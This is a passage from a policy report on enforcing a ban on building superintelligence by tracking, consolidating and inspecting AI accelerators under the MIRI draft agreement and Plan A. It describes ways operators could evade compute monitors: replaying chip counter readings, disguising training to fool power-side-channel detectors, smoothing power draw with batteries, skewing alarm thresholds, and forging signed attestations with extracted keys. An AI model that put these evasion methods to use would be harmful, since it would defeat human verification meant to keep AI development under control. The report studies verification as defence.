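The cases also took years. Prosecutors say the $2.5 billion scheme began in October 2023, 29 months before they announced charges, and they date Lui's alleged exports to 2023 and 2024. Investigations this slow could not interrupt a forbidden run that takes days or weeks, but an authority can still learn from them where chips went, and one arrest can fill several years of gaps in a register. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment of Lui cites bank records, emails and a packing list for 27 servers with H100 chips, for which he paid about $7.6 million.

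According to the indictment, Sun helped to stage dummy servers in December 2025 and misled a Commerce Department officer who had come to see machines that were already in China. A ban's inspectors would be much harder to deceive in this way if they switched the machines on and read the serial numbers from the chips instead of just counting boxes.

The US has spent little on enforcement compared with the size of the smuggling trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers made $140 million in three reported cases, more than double the export-control bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). An informant would receive at least $20 million from a $200 million fine, enough to tempt an employee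 who would otherwise stay silent.

### Laws on verifying location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exported chips easier to track. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

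One such mechanism is a ping, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The method shows which region a chip is in but not which building, and a switched-off chip doesn't reply.

Engineers and lobbyists disagree in public about whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies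 outside the United States to run software that can locate its processors for government audits.

The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its name suggests. The version a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*). Periodic inspections would also satisfy it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and the department could address it in the detailed rules.

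The act's larger limitation for a ban is that it covers only chips abroad, while most of the stock is in the United States. The act would still be useful preparation because it would test the technology and require sellers abroad to deal with chips that change hands.

### What a ban would do to prices

An accelerator is worth roughly what it will earn over the rest of its working life. Suppose that a chip earns $8,000 a year after costs and that its owner expects to use it for four more years. Ignoring interest, it is worth $32,000. A ban could change this figure in either direction:

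- If the ban stopped nearly all lawful use, the chip would be worth little more than its parts.
- If it stopped large training runs but allowed inference, and factories kept producing, rents might fall by half and the chip would be worth $16,000.
- If it allowed inference but closed the factories, old chips would have no new competitors. Should rents double and owners keep chips for eight years, the same chip would be worth $128,000.

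The figures are only illustrations, but they show that a fall in lawful demand doesn't by itself determine how the price changes. The MIRI draft agreement would let both inference and monitored production continue, so it is closest to the second case. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes stopping production, which makes higher prices more likely if inference continues.

Prices would start to change before the ban took effect. An owner who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all lawful use will end in a year can count on this year's $8,000 and has a 70 per cent chance of the remaining $24,000. The chip is then worth $24,800 to that owner, who gains by selling to anyone who offers more. The most likely buyers are people who doubt that the ban will come or don't intend to obey it, so early trading would tend to move chips away from the most law-abiding owners. Other owners would hoard chips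 because they expected a generous buyback or scarcity.

A government can limit both problems by choosing a record date before it announces the ban. Whoever owned a chip on that date would have to produce it or name the buyer. Sellers would then have a reason to keep good records and to avoid buyers they couldn't identify later.

Once the ban is in force, a dishonest owner compares two prices. Selling illegally pays, on average, if

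*U* − *L* > *q* × *F*

where *U* is the price from an unlicensed buyer, *L* the lawful price, *q* the chance that the authorities catch the seller, and *F* the penalty per chip. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips in China can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $30,000 chip, the gap is $15,000 to $30,000. If the authorities catch a quarter of sellers, the penalty has to be worth at least $60,000 to $120,000 per chip, in fines or prison. If the lawful price fell to $5,000 and unlicensed buyers still paid $60,000, it would have to be $220,000. A buyback narrows the gap by raising *L*.

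Recent experience suggests that demand for smuggled chips reacts quickly to legal supply. Dealers in China sold about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to the Financial Times, as reported in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July, according to Epoch AI, although China itself then discouraged H20 imports.

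High prices would keep out hobbyists and small companies but not states. A thousand H100s at $60,000 each would cost $60 million, and even at three times that price they would cost less than many military aircraft.

### Halon banks and smuggled CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, also banned production while leaving old stock legal. With a few exemptions, industrial countries stopped making halons, which were used to put out fires, at the end of 1993, and CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and cars, at the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty doesn't count recycled chemicals as production, so people could keep using and trading what already existed.

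Some halon users, such as airlines and armies, couldn't easily switch. Halon banks supplied them with gas from equipment that others no longer needed. When an office replaced the fire-suppression system in its computer room, a contractor recovered the halon, cleaned it, tested its purity and sold it to someone with an essential use. In the United States, the industry's Halon Recycling Corporation put sellers in touch with buyers. Australia's government ran a national bank that collected halon, stored it for essential users and destroyed the surplus. Airliners still carry recycled halon more than thirty years after production ended in industrial countries.

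These banks gave owners a reason to hand halon in rather than release it into the air. A lawful outlet could do the same for accelerators, since an owner who can sell to an inspected facility has less reason to look for a secret buyer.

The CFC trade shows the danger of such an outlet. Tens of millions of American cars still needed CFC-12 when US production ended, and a federal tax of $5.35 a pound in 1995 made legal supplies even more expensive. Factories in Russia and several developing countries were still producing it. Smugglers brought in newly made CFCs and declared them as recycled, which customs officers could hardly disprove because the two are chemically the same. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s were roughly 20,000 tonnes a year.

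Regulators responded by licensing the trade. The US Environmental Protection Agency made importers of used CFCs apply for approval of each shipment and say where the gas had come from, so that officials could check that it really was used. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country should license imports and exports of these chemicals, including used and recycled ones.

Chips are easier to police than CFCs because they have serial numbers, and a chip model designed after the ban can't be passed off as old stock. Smugglers could still give a hidden chip the papers of a scrapped one, so the register has to delete scrapped chips promptly. The illegal market for CFCs shrank as the old cars that used them were scrapped, but demand for forbidden computation could persist for as long as anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

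### Freezing transfers or licensing them

A government could forbid all transfers of accelerators, or allow those that it licenses. A total freeze would be simple to enforce, because any chip found on a lorry would be evidence of an offence and smugglers couldn't pass off their shipments as lawful trade. But it would cause more problems the longer it lasted. Lenders couldn't recover chips from a bankrupt cloud company, which might no longer be paying for guards. Owners could repair broken servers only in secret, and a company that lost its lease on a building would have nowhere to take its machines.

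The MIRI draft agreement calls for licensing, which would keep the market usable only if officials checked the chips as well as the forms. At a minimum, they would need to read the serial numbers before shipment and on arrival, and hold the seller responsible until an inspector confirmed the delivery.

A government could forbid all physical movement of the chips for the first 120 days, until the initial register was due, with exceptions for emergencies and supervised repairs. Ownership could still change, as long as the government received prompt notice naming the people behind the buyer. Loans, foreclosures and company sales can all take place while the chips stay in their racks, and most leases can end without a move if the next user takes over the same room. After the 120 days, the government could license movement, but only to declared facilities. The freeze would be hard on small dealers,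 whose stock would sit unsold, but until the register was ready the authority would have no complete list against which to check a licence.

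## Moving accelerators into inspected facilities

If a government lets chips move only to declared facilities, those facilities need room for them. Consolidation means gathering accelerators into a limited number of these facilities. It changes who may inspect the chips and sometimes where they are, but it doesn't transfer them to the state or switch them off. A government could do either without consolidation, by nationalising every data centre but refusing foreign inspectors, or by ordering a shutdown but leaving the chips where they are.

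Under the MIRI draft agreement, a company with 50,000 H100s in one building would keep the building, the chips and its customers, but would have to admit inspectors. A university with 64 H100s would send its eight servers to a declared facility and log in to them over the internet.

### Article V of the MIRI draft agreement

Under Article V, each party has 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities. Clusters above 10,000 H100e can generally stay where they are if the operator can secure the site and install monitoring equipment; otherwise the chips have to move. Clusters below 1,000 H100e have to move even if their sites could be secured. Scher and colleagues give no rule for the sizes in between, so officials would presumably decide case by case whether guarding a site costs less than moving its chips.

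Owners keep legal title to relocated chips and can still use them remotely for permitted workloads. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, because cloud customers already work on machines they never see. Owners would still lose some freedom, since someone else's staff would control repairs and upgrades. The draft's appendix suggests that governments could make the move more attractive by subsidising electricity.

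The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This would rule out a ship or an Arctic station. The 12 hours start at the airport, so flights and visas add to the delay. A cluster of about 23,400 H100e, running at 8-bit precision and half its top speed, could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 hours. The largest sites therefore need people or monitoring devices on site at all times, which another article of the draft requires. The draft sets no maximum number of sites, but it forbids parties to use more than can be monitored, and the technical body can order a party to consolidate further.

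Article V requires 14 days' notice and approval for transfers, and it lets inspectors observe them. If the chips cross a border, both governments must agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, such as a flood, the owner can move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

Article V also asks parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because halls that contain both may be harder to check. Some modern hardware makes this impossible, such as AMD's MI300A, which combines an ordinary processor and an accelerator in one package. Scher and colleagues concede that the separation isn't strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

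### Power, racks and transport

One estimate relevant to how much hardware would have to move is that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. It comes from *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a US–China agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040 but not ban it permanently.

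Suppose the other 1 per cent of a stock of 50 million H100e had to move. If they were all H100s, they would fill 62,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or roughly 400 lorry-loads. Transport on this scale is routine. But each server draws up to about 10 kW, so the receiving sites would need some 640 MW of spare power, plus cooling. That is only about 1 per cent of what the world's AI data centres would need at full load, but it has to be available in the countries where the receiving sites are, and a new grid connection can take years.

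A ban would free some capacity, because developers would have to stop their large training runs. Operators could switch off the idle chips and use that power for incoming servers, though the facilities might not suit them. A conventional rack has room for five H100 servers but often supplies only 5 to 10 kW, enough for one at most. A newer hall built for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 chips that draws about 120 kW, may not move enough air to cool older servers. Google's TPUs use their own racks and links, but most are already in Google's large data centres and would not have to move.

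Chips that arrive before there is power for them could be kept in sealed storage, but their owners couldn't use them in the meantime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation may require new buildings and take longer than finding the chips. They want governments to prepare receiving sites, cameras and trained staff before the agreement takes effect. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for centralising computing capacity as medium readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

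Chips could also be stolen or swapped in transit. A lorry carrying 100 servers holds 800 H100s, worth about $24 million at 2025 prices. If thieves networked them, they could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Replacing the servers with dummies would be harder to notice than a robbery, as the Super Micro case suggests. Besides checking serial numbers at both ends, inspectors could seal every server and travel with the load. The draft lets the technical body demand chain-of-custody records, but the people who sign them may be unreliable, so the United States and China would probably each want someone on the lorry.

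### Military and intelligence sites

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100, and could pass 10^24 FLOP in just over six hours. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors move freely around it, even though China would find it hard to ignore.

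The MIRI draft agreement allows different checks at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that some agencies will want no monitoring at all, and they warn that special treatment could damage the agreement if other parties think it unfair. One model is managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host cover equipment and close off rooms if it addresses the inspectors' concern in some other way. At El Capitan, inspectors might measure the electricity entering the building and the data leaving it without seeing a screen. This would show them how heavily the machine was being used but give them much less information about what it was computing.

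An outright exemption would have to be very small to be safe. Even 100 H100e could pass the limit in about four months, and a weapons laboratory would have little use for so few. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons, such as drones. Consolidation wouldn't work for those devices anyway, because armies need to use them in the field.

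### Why the sites would have to be few

Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying all the chips. Their case rests on an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody can yet monitor today's chips securely from a distance.
2. Inspectors therefore need physical access to them.
3. Inspectors will be scarce.
4. The chips therefore have to be in a small number of places.

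The claim about distance depends on the state of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or restrict its use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) presents them as the main alternative or complement to controlling where hardware goes. In one common design, the chip signs a statement about the software it is running with a secret key it holds, and an inspector anywhere can check the signature. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, calls such mechanisms the gold standard in some sense, but points out that the adversary here may be a state that owns the chips and can tamper with them at leisure. A government laboratory that extracted the key could sign false statements about what the chip was running.

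Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that ideal versions of the chip features needed for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. They assumed that a capable state might try to cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from then, which means the ideal versions would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. The industry would then need about four more years to produce new chips with these features. Retrofitting existing chips might take one to two years if authorities were already tracking them, so remote monitoring of those chips could begin between late 2028 and late 2032. Retrofitting would be the only option if a ban closed the chip factories.

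Several proposals look faster. *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes monitoring technology that could be ready in one to two years, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander helped write parts of *AI 2040*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that technicians could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts and attach to existing hardware. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop about prototypes of network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines. Engineers there were weighing programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, against FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that are more secure.

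All of these proposals still require site visits. The *System overview* requires guards, access controls and inspection first, because someone has to confirm that the devices are wired correctly. Aarne has since proposed, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, combining signed reports from the chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Even a retrofit for remote monitoring would require a technician to reach every chip. The first step of the argument therefore still holds, at least for the next few years.

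The second step follows from the first unless inspectors can learn enough from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the host's permission and those that need special hardware. Satellites belong to the first group, but their images don't show what a building's chips are computing. Without the special hardware, inspectors are left with methods that need the host's permission.

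The scarcity of inspectors is the weakest part of the argument for moving the accelerators. Suppose the 500,000 H100e in small clusters are spread over 5,000 places. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and at that rate the 5,000 places would need 10,000 inspectors. If authorities merged the clusters into 50 sites of 10,000 H100e each, they would need only 100. But even 10,000 inspectors at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 billion a year, a fraction of a per cent of what companies spend on AI hardware and buildings. Trained inspectors would be scarce in the first years, but more funding could eventually end the shortage.

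Cameras and seals also reduce the need for people. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The argument for moving accelerators into inspected facilities is therefore convincing for the early years of a ban, when people and devices would both be scarce. Later, an authority with good monitoring devices could let small clusters return to their owners' premises. A permanent ban should provide for that, since otherwise universities and small companies would continue to bear the burden after the shortage had ended.

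Monitoring devices can raise false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and recommends testing for typical false alarms beforehand. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the claim that such a system is "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the devices and the inspectors. He is right that the word is wrong, but rivals could still need much less trust than they do now if each brought its own inspectors and tested the other's equipment.

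### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

Nvidia opposes building tracking and shutdown controls into its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, explained why in an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will eventually find, and that customers abroad would stop trusting American hardware. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The chip gave the authorities a way to listen in, but within about a year a researcher found a way around that control. Reber accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that locates a lost phone.

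Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier to ask whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor. The security concern is still real, because anyone who stole the key to a universal switch could stop millions of chips at once. The concern applies less to location reporting, which Nvidia now plans to require of some foreign cloud companies.

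Moving accelerators into guarded buildings largely avoids the need to alter the chips, because inspectors can cut the power at a circuit breaker. Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre controls, including kill switches, as technically ready. They gave on-chip controls their lowest rating, which is for technologies that lack even working prototypes.

### Seizure by the host state

Other states can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones, and can destroy them more easily in a crisis. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to break the agreement. But having fewer sites also makes it easier for the host's own soldiers to occupy them.

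North Korea did something similar with nuclear material in December 2002, when it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon site, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods were in storage, and expelled the inspectors. Because of the seals, the world knew at once what was happening, but the seals could not stop it. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

Consolidation would add little to this danger in the United States and China, because nearly all their capacity is already in large data centres. It could matter more in a small country. If 50 laboratories each have 100 H100e, a government that wants to misuse the chips has to collect them first. Consolidation would put all 5,000 H100e in one hall, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days if the machines are networked. The operator could keep the relocated clusters on separate networks, so that a host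 would need time to rewire them, or the country could house its chips in another member state.

### Power over computing

Whoever runs the declared facilities, or can switch them off, gains power over everyone who depends on them. Part of that power would go to companies, because the obvious place to move other owners' chips is the data centers of the five American firms that own most of the world's capacity. A start-up could become the tenant of a competitor that sets its rent and repairs its machines. Regulators would need to set the rent and guarantee equal service, much as they do for small telephone companies that use a larger company's lines.

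The greater concern is political. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends chip regulation by comparing it to American rules for addictive medicines. Drug factories and pharmacies register, keep records and admit inspectors, and most people hardly notice. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to the 95th. The comparison works well for paperwork but doesn't cover Plan A's provision that either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time, since no foreign government can close America's pharmacies.

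The MIRI draft agreement would let its technical body order an operator to power down chips whose use it can't verify, and let its Executive Council disable them remotely. But either of the Council's two founding members can block its decisions and veto those of the technical body. So neither country could use these powers against the other's chips without the other's consent, although these two countries are the most able to build superintelligence.

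Plan A closes that gap, but it would also give each country a means of blackmail. If hospitals and banks came to depend on models in these data centres, a rival could threaten to shut the models down during a trade dispute. The United States would be more exposed to this threat because it has about seven times as much AI capacity as China. American negotiators would probably resist the plan, but they might accept a switch that worked only after inspectors had lost access to a site.

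### Joint and multinational custody

Under Plan A, the United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. The interview with the plan's lead author also includes a more unusual proposal that the United States might build its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada. Each site would then be next door to the rival, which could destroy it with less risk of a world war than if it had to attack the owner's territory.

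A treaty body could also own the chips itself, as the IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium for nuclear fuel. The agency stocked the reserve in 2019 in Kazakhstan, which hosts it under a formal agreement.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Location | Who could stop them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | present owners | mostly where they are now | Executive Council, by consensus | the US and China can each protect their own chips |
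| Plan A, existing chips | present owners | licensed sites in each country | the US or China alone | either could use the switch as a threat |
| Plan A, new data centres | American or Chinese companies | third countries | the rival, by switch or by force | the host country could seize them |
| International ownership | a treaty body | any willing host | the treaty body | the host could seize them, and the body would be very powerful |

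Third-country sites would be of little help in dealing with the chips that already exist. Moving even a tenth of the American stock abroad would require shipping the equivalent of several million H100s and finding gigawatts of power for them. A one-gigawatt data centre would draw more than half as much power as all of Mongolia uses at peak demand. If a permanent ban closed the chip factories, there would also be few new data centres to build.

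International ownership would make a seizure plainly illegal, but it would not add any guards. It would also require governments to buy or expropriate tens of millions of chips, whereas inspection would leave the chips with their owners. National custody with foreign inspectors on site therefore looks like the most practical arrangement for most of the chips. International ownership might suit a smaller number, such as those belonging to countries that can't afford their own guarded facility.

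## What the inspected accelerators may be used for

If a ban lets owners keep their chips under inspection, it has to define the permitted workloads, which are the computations allowed on those chips. Answering a customer's question with an existing chatbot would probably be permitted, but training a larger successor would not. Much of what people do with accelerators falls between the two.

### Candidates for permission

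The table lists the main candidates and how the MIRI draft agreement treats them.

| Workload | Treatment in the draft | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | allowed if inspectors can verify it | the models might do AI research |
| Scientific simulation | allowed if inspectors can verify it | it could serve as cover for training |
| Medical or driving systems | may receive an exemption from the training limits | a general model could carry a narrow label |
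| Safety evaluations | may receive an exemption | some of the methods also make models more capable |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed | many small runs could add up to a research programme |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | needs approval | inspectors see the developer's code and data |

Article IV lets the treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. An exempt training run could exceed even 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

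Labels such as "medical technology" are easy to abuse. A company could train a general language model further on medical journals and apply for the exemption, although the model could still write software or plan research. A network that takes in a scan and gives the probability of a tumour can do neither. The exemption should therefore depend on a system's inputs, outputs and training data, rather than on its customers' industry. Inspectors would expect a driving system to learn from camera footage, and a developer who also wanted to train it on millions of computer programs would have to justify that.

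Safety research is harder to classify. Much of it only involves running existing models, for instance to check whether they deceive testers. But evaluators sometimes train a model a little further to find out what it can do, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. The draft mentions only safety evaluations, so an alignment researcher who wanted to train a new model above 10^22 FLOP would probably need the same approval as anyone else.

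### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

A ban can list the forbidden uses and allow all others, or do the reverse. If it lists the forbidden uses, a hospital can try a new kind of software without asking anyone, but a researcher can also use a newly invented training method that the drafters didn't foresee. Listing the allowed uses stops that researcher, but officials then have to rule on every harmless new use.

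The MIRI draft agreement combines prohibitions with an approved list. It forbids large training runs and leaves most other uses open, but medium-sized runs need permission, and the agreement has a list of approved techniques for them. Developers must submit all the code and data for these runs, along with an estimate of the computation. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues contradict the approval requirement in their own commentary, which says that runs of this size need only be reported. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and requiring approval is safer.

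As a fallback, Article VII lets the technical body have unverifiable chips switched off, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stay off. This power matters more than either list because, in practice, owners could run only what inspectors can check. Owners would also have a reason to help build better monitoring equipment.

The United States or China could still use its veto to keep its own unverified chips running. Requiring chips to stay off until both countries accepted the checks would close this gap, because a veto would then keep them off.

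### How inspectors could tell inference from training

Both inference and training pass data through the model. Training then goes on to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, exchanges those results among the chips and changes the parameters. Inspectors look for signs of these extra steps, and a full check could run as follows:

1. The operator declares every job, with its model, its chips and its running time.
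2. Technicians slow down or record the traffic between chips.
3. Meters record how much power the chips draw.
4. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on machines they trust.
5. They compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, and investigate any difference.

**Limits on bandwidth.** Suppose several servers train a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each. After every step, each server must send corrections for the whole model, about 200 GB. This takes 4 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link, but 27 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s link. A server that answers questions sends only a few kilobytes of text at a time. Scher and colleagues therefore think slow links would effectively confine chips to inference, given the algorithms of 2025.

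Some fast links between servers would have to remain, because the largest models don't fit into one server even for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that traffic within a server may not distinguish training from inference, since both benefit from fast links. It suggests one-way connections, which would let data flow from the model's early layers to its later ones but block the return flow that training requires. These would probably need custom equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fool them. Developers can also reduce training traffic by exchanging corrections less often. The draft bans research on such methods, but some are already published.

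Counting the chips in a job would not work between states. A cloud company might notice a customer who uses thousands of chips for weeks, but a government that controls the whole data centre can divide the work into small, innocent-looking jobs.

**Readings from the chip.** Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that measure power, temperature, memory use and so on. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second without slowing the chips or exposing any code, parameters or data. An alternative that uses a debugging tool makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long. The operator's own software reports the counters, though, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from an innocent job. Counters are suitable for checking companies within a country, but much less so for checking a rival state.

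**Current into one chip.** An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, and trained software to sort them. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power, which occurs when the chip updates the parameters and has to wait for its memory.

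They then tried four ways of disguising the training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective one trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the updates with ordinary inference. The software missed many of these samples when it had no special rule to look for the dip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was trained only on permitted work on one H200 and flags anything else. This suits a list of permitted uses, because once operators must declare every job, any undeclared job is a violation, whether or not it is training. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

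An operator could sabotage such a monitor by running some training while inspectors record the permitted work. When training made up about 5 per cent of the samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the alarm by running training themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, since a monitor based on a few minutes of recordings from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

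Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would overwhelm inspectors unless another test could dismiss most alarms automatically. Precise readings for each chip may also require engineers to alter the servers and fit thousands of devices, whereas a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, according to Baker and colleagues.

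**Power of the whole data centre.** About once a second, the chips in a large training run all pause computing to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chatbot use doesn't produce this rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested software that detects training by following the rhythm, even when it drifts. The software needs only two power readings a second.

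One false alarm in every hundred five-minute samples would still mean about three a day at each site. Combining a day's samples reduced this to roughly one false alarm per thousand site-days. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm nearly disappeared. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93 per cent more computation for the same result. After a day, the test still missed about one disguised run in eight, and it would have missed nearly all of those however long it continued.

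All the power traces came from a simulation, so these rates may not hold in a real data centre. Batch jobs that run an existing model over a large set of documents can have a similar rhythm and set off the alarm. An operator could also flatten the signal with batteries, which data centres may install anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

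The table compares the four tests. Their data and definitions differ, so the figures don't rank the methods.

| Method | Overall result | Against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Current into one chip, with software that recognises training | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Current into one chip, compared with permitted work | at least 99.9% of training detected | same, but without the add-on disguise |
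| Simulated meter for a whole data centre | at least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute samples, or 87% of runs within a day |

A power meter is better at recognising training than at measuring how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and the numbers being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings from A100 chips could, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

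On a site with 100,000 H100s whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers, even 5.9 per cent of capacity would be enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about two days. A rival therefore can't safely ignore a small unexplained difference in the energy accounts, and inspectors also need evidence about what kind of work the chips were doing.

Inspectors can check declared inference jobs by rerunning a random sample of them. For each job, the operator records the question, the model that answered it and the random numbers used to choose the words. Inspectors later repeat the calculation on their own machine. Even if the operator is honest, the two answers can differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so the inspectors calculate how likely the declared model was to produce the recorded answer.

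*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method of this kind for catching thieves who smuggle out a model's parameters by hiding them in its answers. With one open model, the method slowed such theft at least 200-fold at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. It was not designed to detect hidden training, but it suggests that inspectors could establish whether an answer came from the declared model.

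Inspectors who had verified a site's jobs would still not know what else its chips did. If the site could produce 100 billion words a day and the verified jobs account for 60 billion, the chips should have been idle about 40 per cent of the time, which inspectors could check against the power readings. They can also check approved training by starting from one saved copy of the model and seeing whether training it on the declared data produces the next copy.

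**Limits on numerical precision.** Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI usually works with 16 bits or fewer. Article VII would let the technical body restrict precision to separate AI from other work. An H100 is about thirty times slower at 64 bits than at 8, so 10,000 of them limited to 64 bits would need about five weeks to pass 10^24 FLOP instead of 28 hours. The restriction would be useful at a weather centre, but it would do little to separate inference from training, since developers already train at 8 bits. Somebody would also have to make sure that the operator couldn't undo it.

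For accelerators that already exist, the realistic option for now is therefore to combine meters, slow cables and reruns, backed by inspectors on site. These measures have different weaknesses, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination in a working data centre, and governments could fund such a trial long before they agree on a ban.

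### Trade secrets and user data

For training runs that need approval, Article IV gives the technical body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. The body must log who looks at the data, and inspectors may not take any storage devices away. But inspectors can remember what they read, and the body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. An American company that applied for approval would in effect be showing its training code to the Chinese government.

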